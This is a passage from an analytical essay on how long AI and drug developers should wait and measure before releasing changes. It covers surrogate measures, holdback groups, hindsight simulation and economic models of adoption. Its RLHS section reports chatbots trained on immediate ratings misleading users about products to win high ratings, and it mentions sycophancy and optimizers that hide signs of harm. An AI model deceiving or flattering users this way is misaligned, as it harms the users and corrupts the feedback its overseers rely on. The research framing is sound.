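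Outsiders sometimes check products after release. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* used more than 4,000 prompts to compare ChatGPT's behaviour before and after OpenAI launched a teen mode in August 2026. Some protections worked, but others failed or had got worse. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent, and none of these conversations triggered an alert. The results came out seven weeks after the launch. Like OpenAI's own tests, they cover the product's behaviour but not what happens to the teenagers.

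### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic has introduced waits earlier, during model development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs the company, argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies should slow down enough to do it safely. He announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment.

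Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable. The aim is to stop AI from speeding up its own development beyond human control. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for the same purpose. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes Anthropic's shorter wait partly to pressure from investors and competitors, and says Amodei may lengthen it over time.

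Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates the effect of these waits with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. In that model, the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, because other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. If Anthropic maintains the 14-day wait, it postpones the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All of these figures are medians of very uncertain forecasts.

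Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is consistent with Lifland's estimate, since a delay can erase much of a company's lead while hardly changing when dangerous AI arrives. One commenter on StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between training runs. Another pointed out that Anthropic had made other sacrifices, such as moving researchers to safety work.

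A wait helps to detect problems only if people use the time to look for them. The Straits Times reports that the training delay helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Fourteen days would be enough to notice something as obvious as GPT-4o's flattery. But if a model has a subtle flaw that staff take 90 days to notice, a 14-day wait would still let it help build its successors for 76 days before they notice.

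These intervals are mostly too short to measure effects on users. If people responded to a new model at the same rate as they do to a change in a recommender's ranking, two weeks of use would show 27% of the eventual effect, six weeks 62%, and 90 days 87%. Even the short randomized trials of chatbots took three or four weeks. None of the intervals is long enough to detect a harm that appears after a year, and Anthropic didn't design them for that.

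### Rules on monitoring after release

Some laws require companies to monitor their products after release. Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime. "High-risk" covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, but not normally general chatbots. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) also commit to monitoring after release, mainly for severe dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation.

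California's companion chatbot law, SB 243 (2025), comes closer to the harms discussed here. From July 2027, operators have to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. Without a comparison group, nobody could tell whether a rise in that number meant that the chatbot was harming people, had become better at recognising distress, or just had more users.

California's SB 53 (2025) requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, such as injuries caused by a model its developer has lost control of. Amodei proposes that developers disclose serious incidents, assess the risks of each new frontier model, and give outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, advocates similar steps. If asked,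 evaluators with that much access could check whether a company has kept its holdback group and followed its stop rule.

None of these rules requires a chatbot company to keep a comparison group or to measure its users' well-being a year after a release. Incident reports are also a poor way to catch a harm like the one in the worked case, because a gradual fall in average well-being involves no event to report.

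### How staged releases fail

The most common mistake is probably watching the first cohort for too short a time. Suppose the harm in the worked case builds steadily, reaching 0.1 standard deviations after a year. After three months it is only 0.025, and detecting it takes 16 times as many people as at one year, or about 25,000 per group at follow-up. After two weeks, detecting it takes more than a million people per group.

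Early users can also differ from later ones. People who sign up for an alpha test probably like the product already. Businesses are a sensible first group for a model with dangerous hacking skills, but observing employees who use it to write code will show little about how it affects lonely people at home. Leaving out teenagers or people in poor mental health protects them during the test, but any harm specific to them will appear only after the full release.

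Existing users are a biased sample too. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), an earlier survey of 1,131 Character.AI users, accepted only people who had used the service for more than a month, half of them for more than a year. It therefore missed anyone who had a bad experience and left in the first few weeks. A company can avoid this bias by also assigning new users to versions at random on the day they join, and by continuing to survey those who leave.

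Holdback groups tend to end early, sometimes for good reasons. After regulators authorized the first covid vaccines in December 2020, the makers offered them to people in the placebo groups, because withholding them would have been wrong. This also ended the best comparison for long-term effects. A software company has weaker reasons, such as the cost of running an old model or complaints from users who want the new features. Once people in the holdback group have the update, returning them to the old version doesn't restore the comparison.

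All of these mistakes are more tempting when early results are good, as they were for the GPT-4o update. Three months into a year-long wait, a product team may have rising ratings, a rival with a newer model, and no evidence of harm. If the company can shorten the wait then, it probably will. Publishing the observation time and the stop rule before launch makes that harder, because outsiders can see if the company departs from them.

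## Getting a slow signal sooner

A company can try to learn sooner what a year-long wait would have shown, rather than cutting the wait short. Halving the delay would roughly double the safe speed of optimization. The company can look for an early measurement that predicts the late outcome, simulate the outcome, or ask users again what they think of the advice after they have acted on it. Each method can go wrong without anyone noticing until the slow results arrive.

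### When an early measurement can stand in for a late one

A *surrogate* is an early measurement used to predict a late outcome, as cancer doctors use the size of a tumour to predict survival. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the usual standard for surrogates in 1989. A surrogate must account for the treatment's whole effect on the late outcome, not just correlate with that outcome. Once we know a patient's surrogate value, also knowing whether the patient got the treatment should not improve our prediction.

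A surrogate can fail this test because the treatment also affects the outcome by another route. Smaller school classes, for example, may raise pupils' later earnings through social skills that exams don't measure. It can also fail because something else drives both the surrogate and the outcome. People with a lot of free time use an app heavily this week and are still using it next year, but getting busy people to use it more this week won't necessarily keep them. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that ignoring such hidden causes leads analysts to overestimate long-term effects. Hidden causes can even produce a *surrogate paradox*, in which a change raises engagement now and lowers retention later.

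### The CAST trial

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested a surrogate that had looked sound. A heart attack often damages the heart's electrical system and causes extra heartbeats. These can turn into ventricular fibrillation, which is quickly fatal, as *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, and a portable monitor could quickly confirm this, so doctors had good reason to expect the drugs to save lives.

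The trial enrolled heart attack survivors with at least six extra heartbeats an hour. Doctors first checked that a drug suppressed each patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo. The treatment had therefore worked in every participant, as judged by the surrogate of fewer extra beats. But after ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo, according to NEJM Journal Watch. That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

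Most of the extra deaths came from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. The drugs must have caused harm in a way that the count of extra beats didn't capture, though the researchers could not say how. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reports that a follow-up trial of a third drug, moricizine, also ended early, after too many patients died of heart problems in their first two weeks on it.

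Evidence against a surrogate has limits too. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors applied CAST's findings to patients with heart conditions the trial had not studied.

### Combining several early measurements

If a treatment works by several routes, a set of surrogates can cover more of them than a single one. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine them. Their method needs an experiment that recorded the early measurements, and a separate set of historical records that contain both the early measurements and the late outcome. It then works like this:

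1. Fit a model to the historical records that predicts the late outcome from the early measurements.
2. Apply the model to everyone in the experiment. Each person's predicted outcome is their *surrogate index*.
3. Compare the average index in the treatment group with the average in the control group.

Suppose that in a chatbot company's records, each weekly hour with friends predicts loneliness 0.05 standard deviations lower a year later, and each late-night chat per week predicts loneliness 0.03 higher. An update costs users 0.4 hours a week with friends and adds one late-night chat. The predicted effect on loneliness is 0.4 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.03, or 0.05 standard deviations, and the company has it within weeks. (The figures are invented.)

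The method assumes that the groups in the experiment differed systematically only in their treatment, which randomization ensures, and that the surrogates together meet Prentice's standard. It also assumes *comparability*, meaning that the same early measurements lead to the same late outcomes in the experiment as in the historical records. In an example from Athey and colleagues, people who clicked on informative advertisements in the past often went on to buy, so a model fitted to those clicks would overestimate sales from a clickbait advertisement. Adding the time people spend on the website to the model should reduce the error, because people who clicked by mistake don't stay.

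They tested the index on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California, which had randomly assigned people in the late 1980s and followed them for nine years. The programme raised employment by 6.4 percentage points on average over that time. Athey and colleagues fitted their model to records from three other places in California and tried to predict the Riverside result from its early data alone:

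| Early data used | Prediction if the early effect simply continues | Prediction from the surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 9 months | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 18 months | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |

With 18 months of data, the index came close to the nine-year result, while the simple method's estimate was nearly double that result. With only nine months of data, the index would have been a third too low. The researchers needed the nine-year result to know that 18 months was enough, so they suggest building a library of surrogates that have proved reliable in several studies of the same kind of programme.

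Athey and colleagues prove that, without the late outcome, the available data cannot contradict the core assumptions taken together. Once the late outcome arrives, a company can predict it from the surrogates and see whether knowing who got the treatment improves the prediction. If it does, part of the effect bypassed the surrogates. Until then, the company can estimate how much such a bypass could matter. If comparability holds and the part of the effect that bypasses the surrogates is at most 0.05 standard deviations, the index is off by at most that amount.

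Netflix has tried a simple version at scale. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, used 14 days of data from 200 A/B tests to predict the results after 63 days. The statistical conclusions agreed about 95% of the time, but this overstates how useful the predictions were, because about 79% of the 63-day results showed no significant difference. Of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the index, 79% were clear successes at 63 days and none were significantly negative. Those launches would have included 65% of all the clear successes.

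In both tests, the researchers used early measurements of an outcome to predict its later value, with employment as the outcome in one and Netflix use in the other. *Evaluating for the long term* reports that this kind of surrogate is often hard to beat. Harms that appear late, such as the cancer caused by DES, have no early version to measure. A company that worries about loneliness has to find intermediate steps, such as less sleep or fewer evenings with friends, and it can only include the steps it has thought of.

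Historical records can also mislead. Pandora, a music service, compared several ways of estimating long-term effects from ordinary usage data with the results of a 21-month experiment on advertising. Some of the estimates had the wrong sign. Experiments are a better source, but companies usually stop the ones that are going badly, so they have less evidence on how surrogates behave when a change does harm.

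### Cancer drugs approved on surrogates

Since 1992, the FDA's accelerated approval programme has let a drug for a serious disease go on sale because it improves an early surrogate measure, such as how often tumours shrink. Its maker must then run a slower confirmatory trial. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) studied 90 uses of cancer drugs approved this way from 2012 to 2020. They estimated that about 179,000 people on Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, received the drugs before the FDA reached a final decision or the study period ended.

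About 80% of these patients took a drug for a use that the FDA later confirmed, and 17% took one for a use that was later withdrawn. Only 45% took a drug for a use that trials have shown to lengthen life, so the confirmation rate alone can make the surrogates look more reliable than they have been shown to be. Part of the gap arises because more than half of accelerated approvals relied on surrogates in the confirmatory trial as well, according to earlier research that Naci and colleagues cite. Such a trial can confirm that a drug shrinks tumours without showing that it lengthens life.

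The slow checks are also often late. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* reports that 31 cancer uses had been withdrawn in the United States by August 2025. For the 23 whose approval rested on trials without a control group, withdrawal took five years on average and ten at most. Of 67 drugs still awaiting confirmation, 18 had missed their deadline. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* reports that withdrawals can be slow even after a confirmatory trial fails.

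In one of the latest withdrawals, on 30 September 2026, the FDA ended its accelerated approval of Zepzelca for people whose small cell lung cancer had grown during or after chemotherapy, because the confirmatory trial did not show longer survival (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*). The drug remains approved for another use.

A missed deadline is itself informative. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 cancer drug uses that the FDA eventually confirmed and found that trials of the most beneficial drugs tended to finish soonest. A software company could likewise treat an overdue comparison with its holdback group as a reason to slow down.

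### Simulating hindsight

With a surrogate, a company still has to wait for something to happen to real users. Simulation removes even that wait. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, train chatbots with *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*, which changes the point at which the evaluator gives feedback:

1. A user asks the chatbot for advice, such as which television to buy.
2. The user, who may be real or simulated, makes a decision.
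3. A language model acting as a *world model* simulates what follows, such as whether the television has the features the user needed.
4. An evaluator, either a person or another model, sees this outcome and then judges the conversation.
5. The usual training methods make the better-judged behaviour more likely.

Someone who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out. The chatbot can influence that guess and earn a high rating by making a bad television sound good. In hindsight simulation, the world model doesn't need to be given the chatbot's sales talk, so exaggeration doesn't improve the simulated television. Liang and colleagues point out that this holds even if the world model is sometimes wrong.

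They tested the method on simulated shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see a table of each product's features and the user could not. A user who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought something unsuitable scored −1. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to the cheapest suitable option. After training on immediate feedback, one small chatbot had an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its users' average score was −0.71. Training on simulated hindsight instead gave a lower rating, 0.41, but a higher score, 0.18. Replacing the large world model with the chatbot's own, much smaller model still gave a score of 0.12.

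Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with the help of one of two chatbots:

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Immediate ratings did not distinguish the two chatbots, although one was clearly worse for its users. This is good evidence that hindsight helps when the chatbot has been hiding something. However, the "late" outcome in this study was already listed in a table before the conversation began, and participants learned it minutes later.

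To catch a harm that takes a year to appear, the simulation has to run for at least a year. Liang and colleagues prove a bound on how much a simulation can miss by stopping early, assuming that people discount the future at a constant rate. At a discount of 1% a day, a 30-day simulation can miss up to 73% of the largest possible difference in value between two answers, while a year-long one can miss only 2.5%. The bound covers only what happens after the simulation stops, not errors the world model makes during the simulated period.

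The method's greatest weakness is that it needs a world model that already accounts for the harm. A simulator based on what doctors knew in 1958 would have shown a pregnant woman taking thalidomide, sleeping well and having a healthy baby. Nobody knows what a year with a sycophantic chatbot does to people, so a world model's prediction would be a guess. Training could also push a chatbot towards advice that the simulator wrongly predicts will turn out well, even though the chatbot can't use persuasion to change the simulator's predictions.

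A company can test a simulator by recording its predictions for a group of current users, waiting, and comparing them with what happened. This is fairer than testing it on famous disasters such as thalidomide, which would prove little because a language model's training data includes how they ended. The test takes as long as the harm takes to appear, but in the meantime the company can use the simulator for harms the company already understands, such as bad purchases.

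### Asking users again later

A company can also wait for real events instead of simulating them, then ask users for a second judgment. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, the 2026 paper that criticizes immediate ratings of advice, tries this with a browser extension called BITE. When someone discusses a topic such as travel or shopping with a chatbot, the extension asks for a rating. If an email about the same subject, such as a hotel booking, arrives later, the extension shows the old conversation and asks again.

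In a two-week trial with eight people, *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* collected second ratings for 71 of 182 conversations, on average 44 hours after the first. Trust changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of them. One participant had confidently passed on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy, then learned from a colleague that the policy no longer existed. Some ratings rose, including one from a student who had since checked the answer against research papers.

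The fall in trust was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), and the study compared five qualities. With five independent tests, there is a 23% chance that at least one would reach significance by luck. Most of the conversations were about homework. The trial shows that people change their minds and that software can record it, but not how often this happens among ordinary users.

Asking later saves time after a harm appears, though it doesn't make the harm appear sooner. The company doesn't have to wait for complaints to accumulate, and it can link each judgment to a particular conversation, which helps with tracing. A few thousand later ratings could also serve as the late outcome in a surrogate index, so the company would learn which early signs predict regret.

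The method gets harder to carry out as the delay grows. Even over two weeks, with paid participants, 61% of conversations had no second rating, partly because the extension requested one only when it found a matching email and missed phone activity. After a year, the Character.AI researchers heard from only 37% of their original participants.

Collecting the later rating also intrudes on users' privacy, since somebody has to keep the old conversation and notice what the user did next. BITE stored browsing history on the user's computer and asked permission to share only the history from between the two ratings. Three of the eight participants still wanted finer control, such as choosing individual web pages. A company that asked after a fixed interval, without reading anyone's email, would intrude less but would often ask before the user had acted on the advice.

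Late ratings miss bad advice when users never discover that it was wrong. The people who thanked Claude after acting on a false belief would probably thank it again a year later. To find out how common this is, a company could have experts check the advice in a small random sample of highly rated conversations. A late rating can also be too low, since good advice sometimes turns out badly.

### When a surrogate becomes a target

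Once a company optimizes for a surrogate, the surrogate becomes another fast proxy, and Goodhart's law applies to it. A participant in the workshop behind *Evaluating for the long term* gave an example. Past experiments might show that people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, so a team sends everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 rises, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60, because people are opening the app for a different reason.

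Something similar may have happened in the Massachusetts hospital trial, where employees' purchases improved but their weight hardly changed. A chatbot company could make the same mistake if it found that users who mention their friends are less lonely a year later and then rewarded its chatbot for bringing up their friends.

Optimizing for a surrogate index can work. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used one to decide how a business should target its customers, then checked the results against 18 months of revenue data. The index's estimates of the effect had been accurate from about the first month. By contrast, choosing customers by their revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat the business's existing approach. But the paper tested only one index on one kind of decision, and a company that retrains its product every few weeks optimizes for a surrogate much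 harder.

How much faster a surrogate lets a company go depends on how much of the harm it catches. Suppose it reveals a fraction c of the harm early enough for the company to reverse that part. Only the remaining 1 − c builds up unseen, so the company can move 1/(1 − c) times as fast as before. If the surrogate catches 80% of the harm, that is five times as fast, and the cafeteria's limit rises from 0.15 kcal a week to about 0.77. If optimization weakens the surrogate until it catches only 50%, the safe speed is just twice the original, and a manager still working at five times the original will accumulate two and a half times the hidden harm that the limit allows. (This is simple arithmetic and assumes that harm grows in proportion to speed.)

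The company can find out the current value of c only by measuring the late outcome again in people who used the product after the company began optimizing for the surrogate. An old validation isn't enough, nor is one from a different kind of change. *Evaluating for the long term* warns that a surrogate learned from experiments on notifications could be very misleading about changes to ranking. To learn an index from experiments alone, a company needs at least as many long experiments as there are surrogates, but one or two can show that an existing index has stopped working.

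It also helps to use some surrogates only for monitoring, not for training. If the chatbot's rewards depend on how often users mention their friends, the company can separately ask a random sample of users how many evenings they spent with friends that week. If the two measurements start to diverge, the company has a reason to slow down before the year's results come in. If they don't, the company still has to wait for those results before moving the base, because both measurements could be missing the same harm.

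## Deciding whether waiting is worth its cost

However good a company's early measurements are, some harm could always take longer to appear. DES caused cancer in some of the daughters of women who took it, and researchers have since studied the granddaughters too. A rule to wait for the slowest signal, taken literally, would therefore forbid any change. But keeping the old version isn't necessarily safe, because it may also be causing harm that appears late.

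A usable rule needs a cut-off, which should depend on how bad the harm would be, how likely it is, and how much of it would remain after the company withdrew the product.

### Where to stop waiting

Suppose that an update is worth b a year to each user, but has a probability p of doing each user a lasting harm S, which appears after D years. Suppose also that a small cohort would be enough to reveal the harm. Keeping the update from everyone else for D years costs each of them b × D and spares them an expected harm of p × S. Waiting is worthwhile if

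p × S > b × D.

Say the update saves each user two hours a year, and the harm would be as bad as losing 100 hours. If the harm takes one year to appear, waiting pays if the harm is more than 2% likely. If it takes ten years, the harm has to be more than 20% likely, and if it takes 50 years or more, waiting never pays. (This is simple arithmetic with invented figures, and it doesn't discount the future.)

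The harm in this example happens once and stays. If the harm instead builds up by d for each year of use and stops growing when the company withdraws the update, then S is d × D. The delay cancels out, and the condition becomes p × d > b. A long delay therefore weakens the case for waiting when the harm happens once, but makes no difference when the harm grows with use.

The rule works badly for enormous harms with tiny, guessed probabilities, because a large enough S would justify waiting forever. A company can reasonably ask for some evidence before it waits, such as a plausible mechanism, a similar product that did the same harm, or a worrying early sign like the nerve damage that made Frances Kelsey cautious about thalidomide. It can also keep measuring after release, so it may still detect a harm beyond the cut-off.

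New drugs' safety records give a rough idea of how many unforeseen harms might emerge in another year of waiting. In Downing and colleagues' sample of 222 drugs, about 4.6% per year had their first safety event between 2.5 and six years after approval, compared with about 1.4% per year after six years. This suggests diminishing returns from waiting, although the sample could not include harms that take as long to appear as those of DES.

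### The case for going slowly

All of this assumes that waiting reveals the harm. Economists disagree about how societies learn whether a new technology is harmful, so they give opposite advice.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that learning takes only time. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may eventually cause a disaster, which would damage every sector using it, and some of those sectors would be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that there will ever be one. If the initial probability is μ₀ and disasters arrive at a rate λ, then after t years without one the probability is

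μ₀e^(−λt) / (μ₀e^(−λt) + 1 − μ₀).

In the main example, the initial probability that a disaster is coming is 20%, and such a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. The probability falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40.

The best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, beginning with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. Adoption is typically *convex*, meaning it starts slowly and then speeds up. In the example, damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors can't switch back. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption takes about 40 years. By the formula, even the first sectors should wait about 18 years.

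If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year, the first sectors should switch earlier, after about nine years, but full adoption takes almost 60. It takes that long because a more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and because most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a delay now loses relatively little of them.

The 60-year figure shouldn't be taken literally. The planner in the model discounts the future by 4% a year, only slightly more than the technology's growth rate, so the technology's output 50 years from now counts for about 90% as much as its output today. People who would benefit from the technology now but won't be alive in 50 years might disagree with that weighting.

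For a company choosing how to release a product, the assumption about learning matters more. Acemoglu and Lensman argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses of a technology without adopting it widely. They acknowledge that early adoption might teach people about the risks, but leave that case to later work.

### The case for going faster

Gans (2024) models that case over two periods in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. Using AI fully for one period gives a benefit b. With probability μ, AI is harmful, and using it fully for one period also does damage d, which is larger than b. The second period counts for a fraction δ of the first.

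People can learn about the harm only by using AI. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy that adopts it, so with full adoption people would find out for certain whether it is harmful.

Suppose first that adoption is reversible. A planner who adopts fully can expect b − μd in the first period. In the second period, the planner keeps AI only if it proved harmless, which is worth δ(1 − μ)b. The total is positive if

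μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb).

With b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, full adoption is worthwhile if harm is less than 39% likely. A planner who could learn nothing would adopt only below b/d, or 25%. So the chance to learn justifies taking a risk that would otherwise be too high. (Gans's 2024 draft prints the denominator as d − δb, which doesn't follow from its own calculation and would raise the limit from 39% to 61%. The conclusion that learning favours adoption holds with either sign.)

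If adoption is irreversible, what people learn is less useful because they can't act on all of it. An optimistic planner should then hold back somewhat. With the same numbers and a 20% chance of harm, the model's expected value is highest when first-period adoption is 69% instead of 100%. A slightly pessimistic planner should still experiment. With a 27% chance of harm, adoption should be about 45%, whereas a planner who could learn nothing would adopt nothing.

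Gans argues that some harms appear only with widespread use. A laboratory can test what an AI model writes, but it can't easily show how students will behave when they all have one, or which jobs will disappear. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's paper, explains that the case for a pause depends on learning about the harms during the pause. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommends small experiments while people can still limit the damage.

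### How delay weakens the case for speed

In Gans's model, full adoption reveals a harm within one period. To see what happens when the harm is slower, suppose that there is no last period, and that harm comes to light only after L periods of full, reversible adoption. (This extension is not in Gans's paper.) The planner expects b − μd in each of the first L periods. After that, there is a 1 − μ chance of enjoying b forever. Adding these up with the discount factor δ, adoption is worthwhile if

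μ ≤ b / [d(1 − δ^L) + δ^L b].

With the same numbers as before, the highest tolerable probability of harm is 77% when L is 1, 45% when L is 5, and 34% when L is 10. The first figure is above Gans's 39% because an endless future makes the information more valuable. As L grows, the tolerable probability approaches 25%, its value when there is nothing to learn. A longer delay therefore weakens the argument for speed, because society endures more of the harm before finding out and waits longer for the benefit of knowing.

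The formula also assumes a choice between full adoption and none. Many harms would show up in a small cohort, so a company could also start with a small cohort. The table compares the options when harm takes ten periods to appear, with the same b, d and δ. Values are in units of one period's benefit to everyone.

| Probability of harm | Everyone at once, reversible | Everyone at once, irreversible | 1% first, then everyone if harmless |
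|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.0 | 6.0 | 3.2 |
| 20% | 4.1 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 1.1 | −2.0 | 2.4 |
| 40% | −1.8 | −6.0 | 2.1 |

If harm is only 10% likely, waiting loses about half of the product's value. At 30%, starting with a small cohort is clearly better, although a reversible release to everyone would still be better than no release. The break-even point is 25% for a reversible release and about 18% for an irreversible one, so at 20%, starting with a small cohort is better only if the company can't undo the release.

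Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a policy with a similar structure. A regulator first decides whether a developer may release an algorithm immediately or must test it in a *sandbox*, a restricted trial. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether the algorithm can be released to the public or must be withdrawn.

Gans's argument for wider adoption is strongest for harms that spread between people, because these tend not to show up in a small, scattered cohort. Even then, a company could release the product to whole schools or towns before releasing it to the whole country.

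### When a harm may already be on its way

So far, the company has been deciding whether to begin, but more often it has already made many changes, and one of them may have started a harm that nobody can see yet. In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, Liski and Salanié (2026) compare this situation to skating away from the shore on ice that gets thinner. The first crack doesn't end the trip, but the ice may break later, and the damage depends on how far from the shore the skater is when it does.

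In Liski and Salanié's model, a planner controls some quantity, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. If the quantity exceeds an unknown threshold, it triggers a catastrophe, which happens after a random delay. The planner can't tell that a catastrophe has been triggered until it happens. They define the *legacy of the past* as the probability that past actions have already triggered a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet.

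Taking steps faster leaves a larger legacy, which is the probability that a catastrophe has been triggered but has not yet happened. Suppose that the threshold is equally likely to lie in any of ten steps, and that a triggered catastrophe takes ten years to happen on average. If a company takes three steps, one year apart, and sees nothing go wrong, the legacy just after the third step is 28%. If the steps are ten years apart, it is 18%. In both cases, the legacy shrinks once the company stops, because each year without a catastrophe is evidence that the company has not crossed the threshold. A pace limit can therefore also be seen as a way to keep the legacy small.

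What the company should do about a large legacy depends on whether retreating would reduce the damage. In Liski and Salanié's simplest example, every further unit of the quantity brings a benefit u and makes the catastrophe worse by v. If triggered catastrophes happen at a rate α and the planner discounts the future at a rate ρ, the comparison is between u and

v × α / (α + ρ).

With an average delay of ten years and a discount rate of 5%, the fraction is two thirds. If u is larger than two thirds of v, retreating gives up more than it saves, so the planner continues. A higher legacy then justifies going further, because the planner may as well enjoy the benefits while they last, and if the legacy is high enough, the planner never stops.

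If u is smaller than two thirds of v, the company should retreat when the legacy is high enough. For example, with u = 1 and v = 6, a company that has already gone further than it would have chosen to explore should hold still if the legacy is below 25% and retreat if it is above. With the legacies calculated earlier, the company that took its three steps a year apart should retreat, while the slower one can stay where it is. As quiet years pass and the legacy falls, the company that retreated should return to its earlier maximum but not go beyond it.

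Liski and Salanié apply the same reasoning to a pandemic that might overwhelm the health system. A planner who mainly wants to prevent deaths may start with a strict lockdown, then relax it gradually as it becomes less likely that a breakdown is on its way. They suggest that different beliefs about the legacy could explain why Sweden had looser rules than Finland and Norway. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't test the model because they infer the beliefs partly from the policies.

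Pressing on will rarely be right for a consumer product, because each new user is another person it could harm. In 1961, every extra month of thalidomide sales meant more children born with malformations. Pressing on makes more sense when withdrawal would achieve almost nothing. For example, if thieves have already posted an AI model's weights online, shutting down the official service won't do much to stop criminals from using the model.

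### What faster drug review gained and cost

Drug regulation provides some evidence on the downsides of slow decisions. In 1992, the US Congress set deadlines for most FDA drug decisions and let the agency charge drug companies fees, which paid for more reviewers. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

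Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that this faster access was worth the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs approved under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons at no more than about 56,000 years, or 40% of the lowest estimate of the gain.

Philipson and colleagues calculated the gain by estimating the economic value of earlier sales to patients and companies and converting it into years of life, rather than by counting lives saved. Their estimate of the loss leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market. Still, only a large error would reverse the conclusion that the old delays were costly.

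Drug-review deadlines seem to have caused safety problems of their own. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, examined 313 drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2004. The FDA approved 97 of them within two months of the deadline. KFF Health News reports that 14% of those 97 later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of the other 216.

These percentages correspond to only about 14 and six drugs, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Psychiatric Times gives a smaller ratio for recalls alone, which were two to three times as likely for drugs approved close to the deadline. Difficult drugs may also take longer to review and so be approved near the deadline. But the comparison group included drugs the FDA approved after the deadline, which were presumably difficult too.

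Later evidence also suggests that rushed decisions are a bigger problem than short reviews. Downing and colleagues found that drugs approved near a deadline had nearly twice the usual rate of safety events, while those reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the usual rate. Carpenter suggested that more flexible deadlines and steadier growth in the FDA's resources might improve safety (Harvard News Office, 2008).

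A faster review doesn't shorten the trials, so the agency decides on the same evidence sooner. A software company can save time in the same way by having analysts ready on the day a one-year comparison ends. Ending the comparison after three months would save more time, but the company would lose the evidence it was waiting for.

### When the optimizer hides the problem

A company can wait for years and learn nothing if the optimizer removes the signs of a harm instead of the harm itself. Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers make the software fail silently. The dashboard improves, but customers have as many problems as before, and probably more as time goes on.

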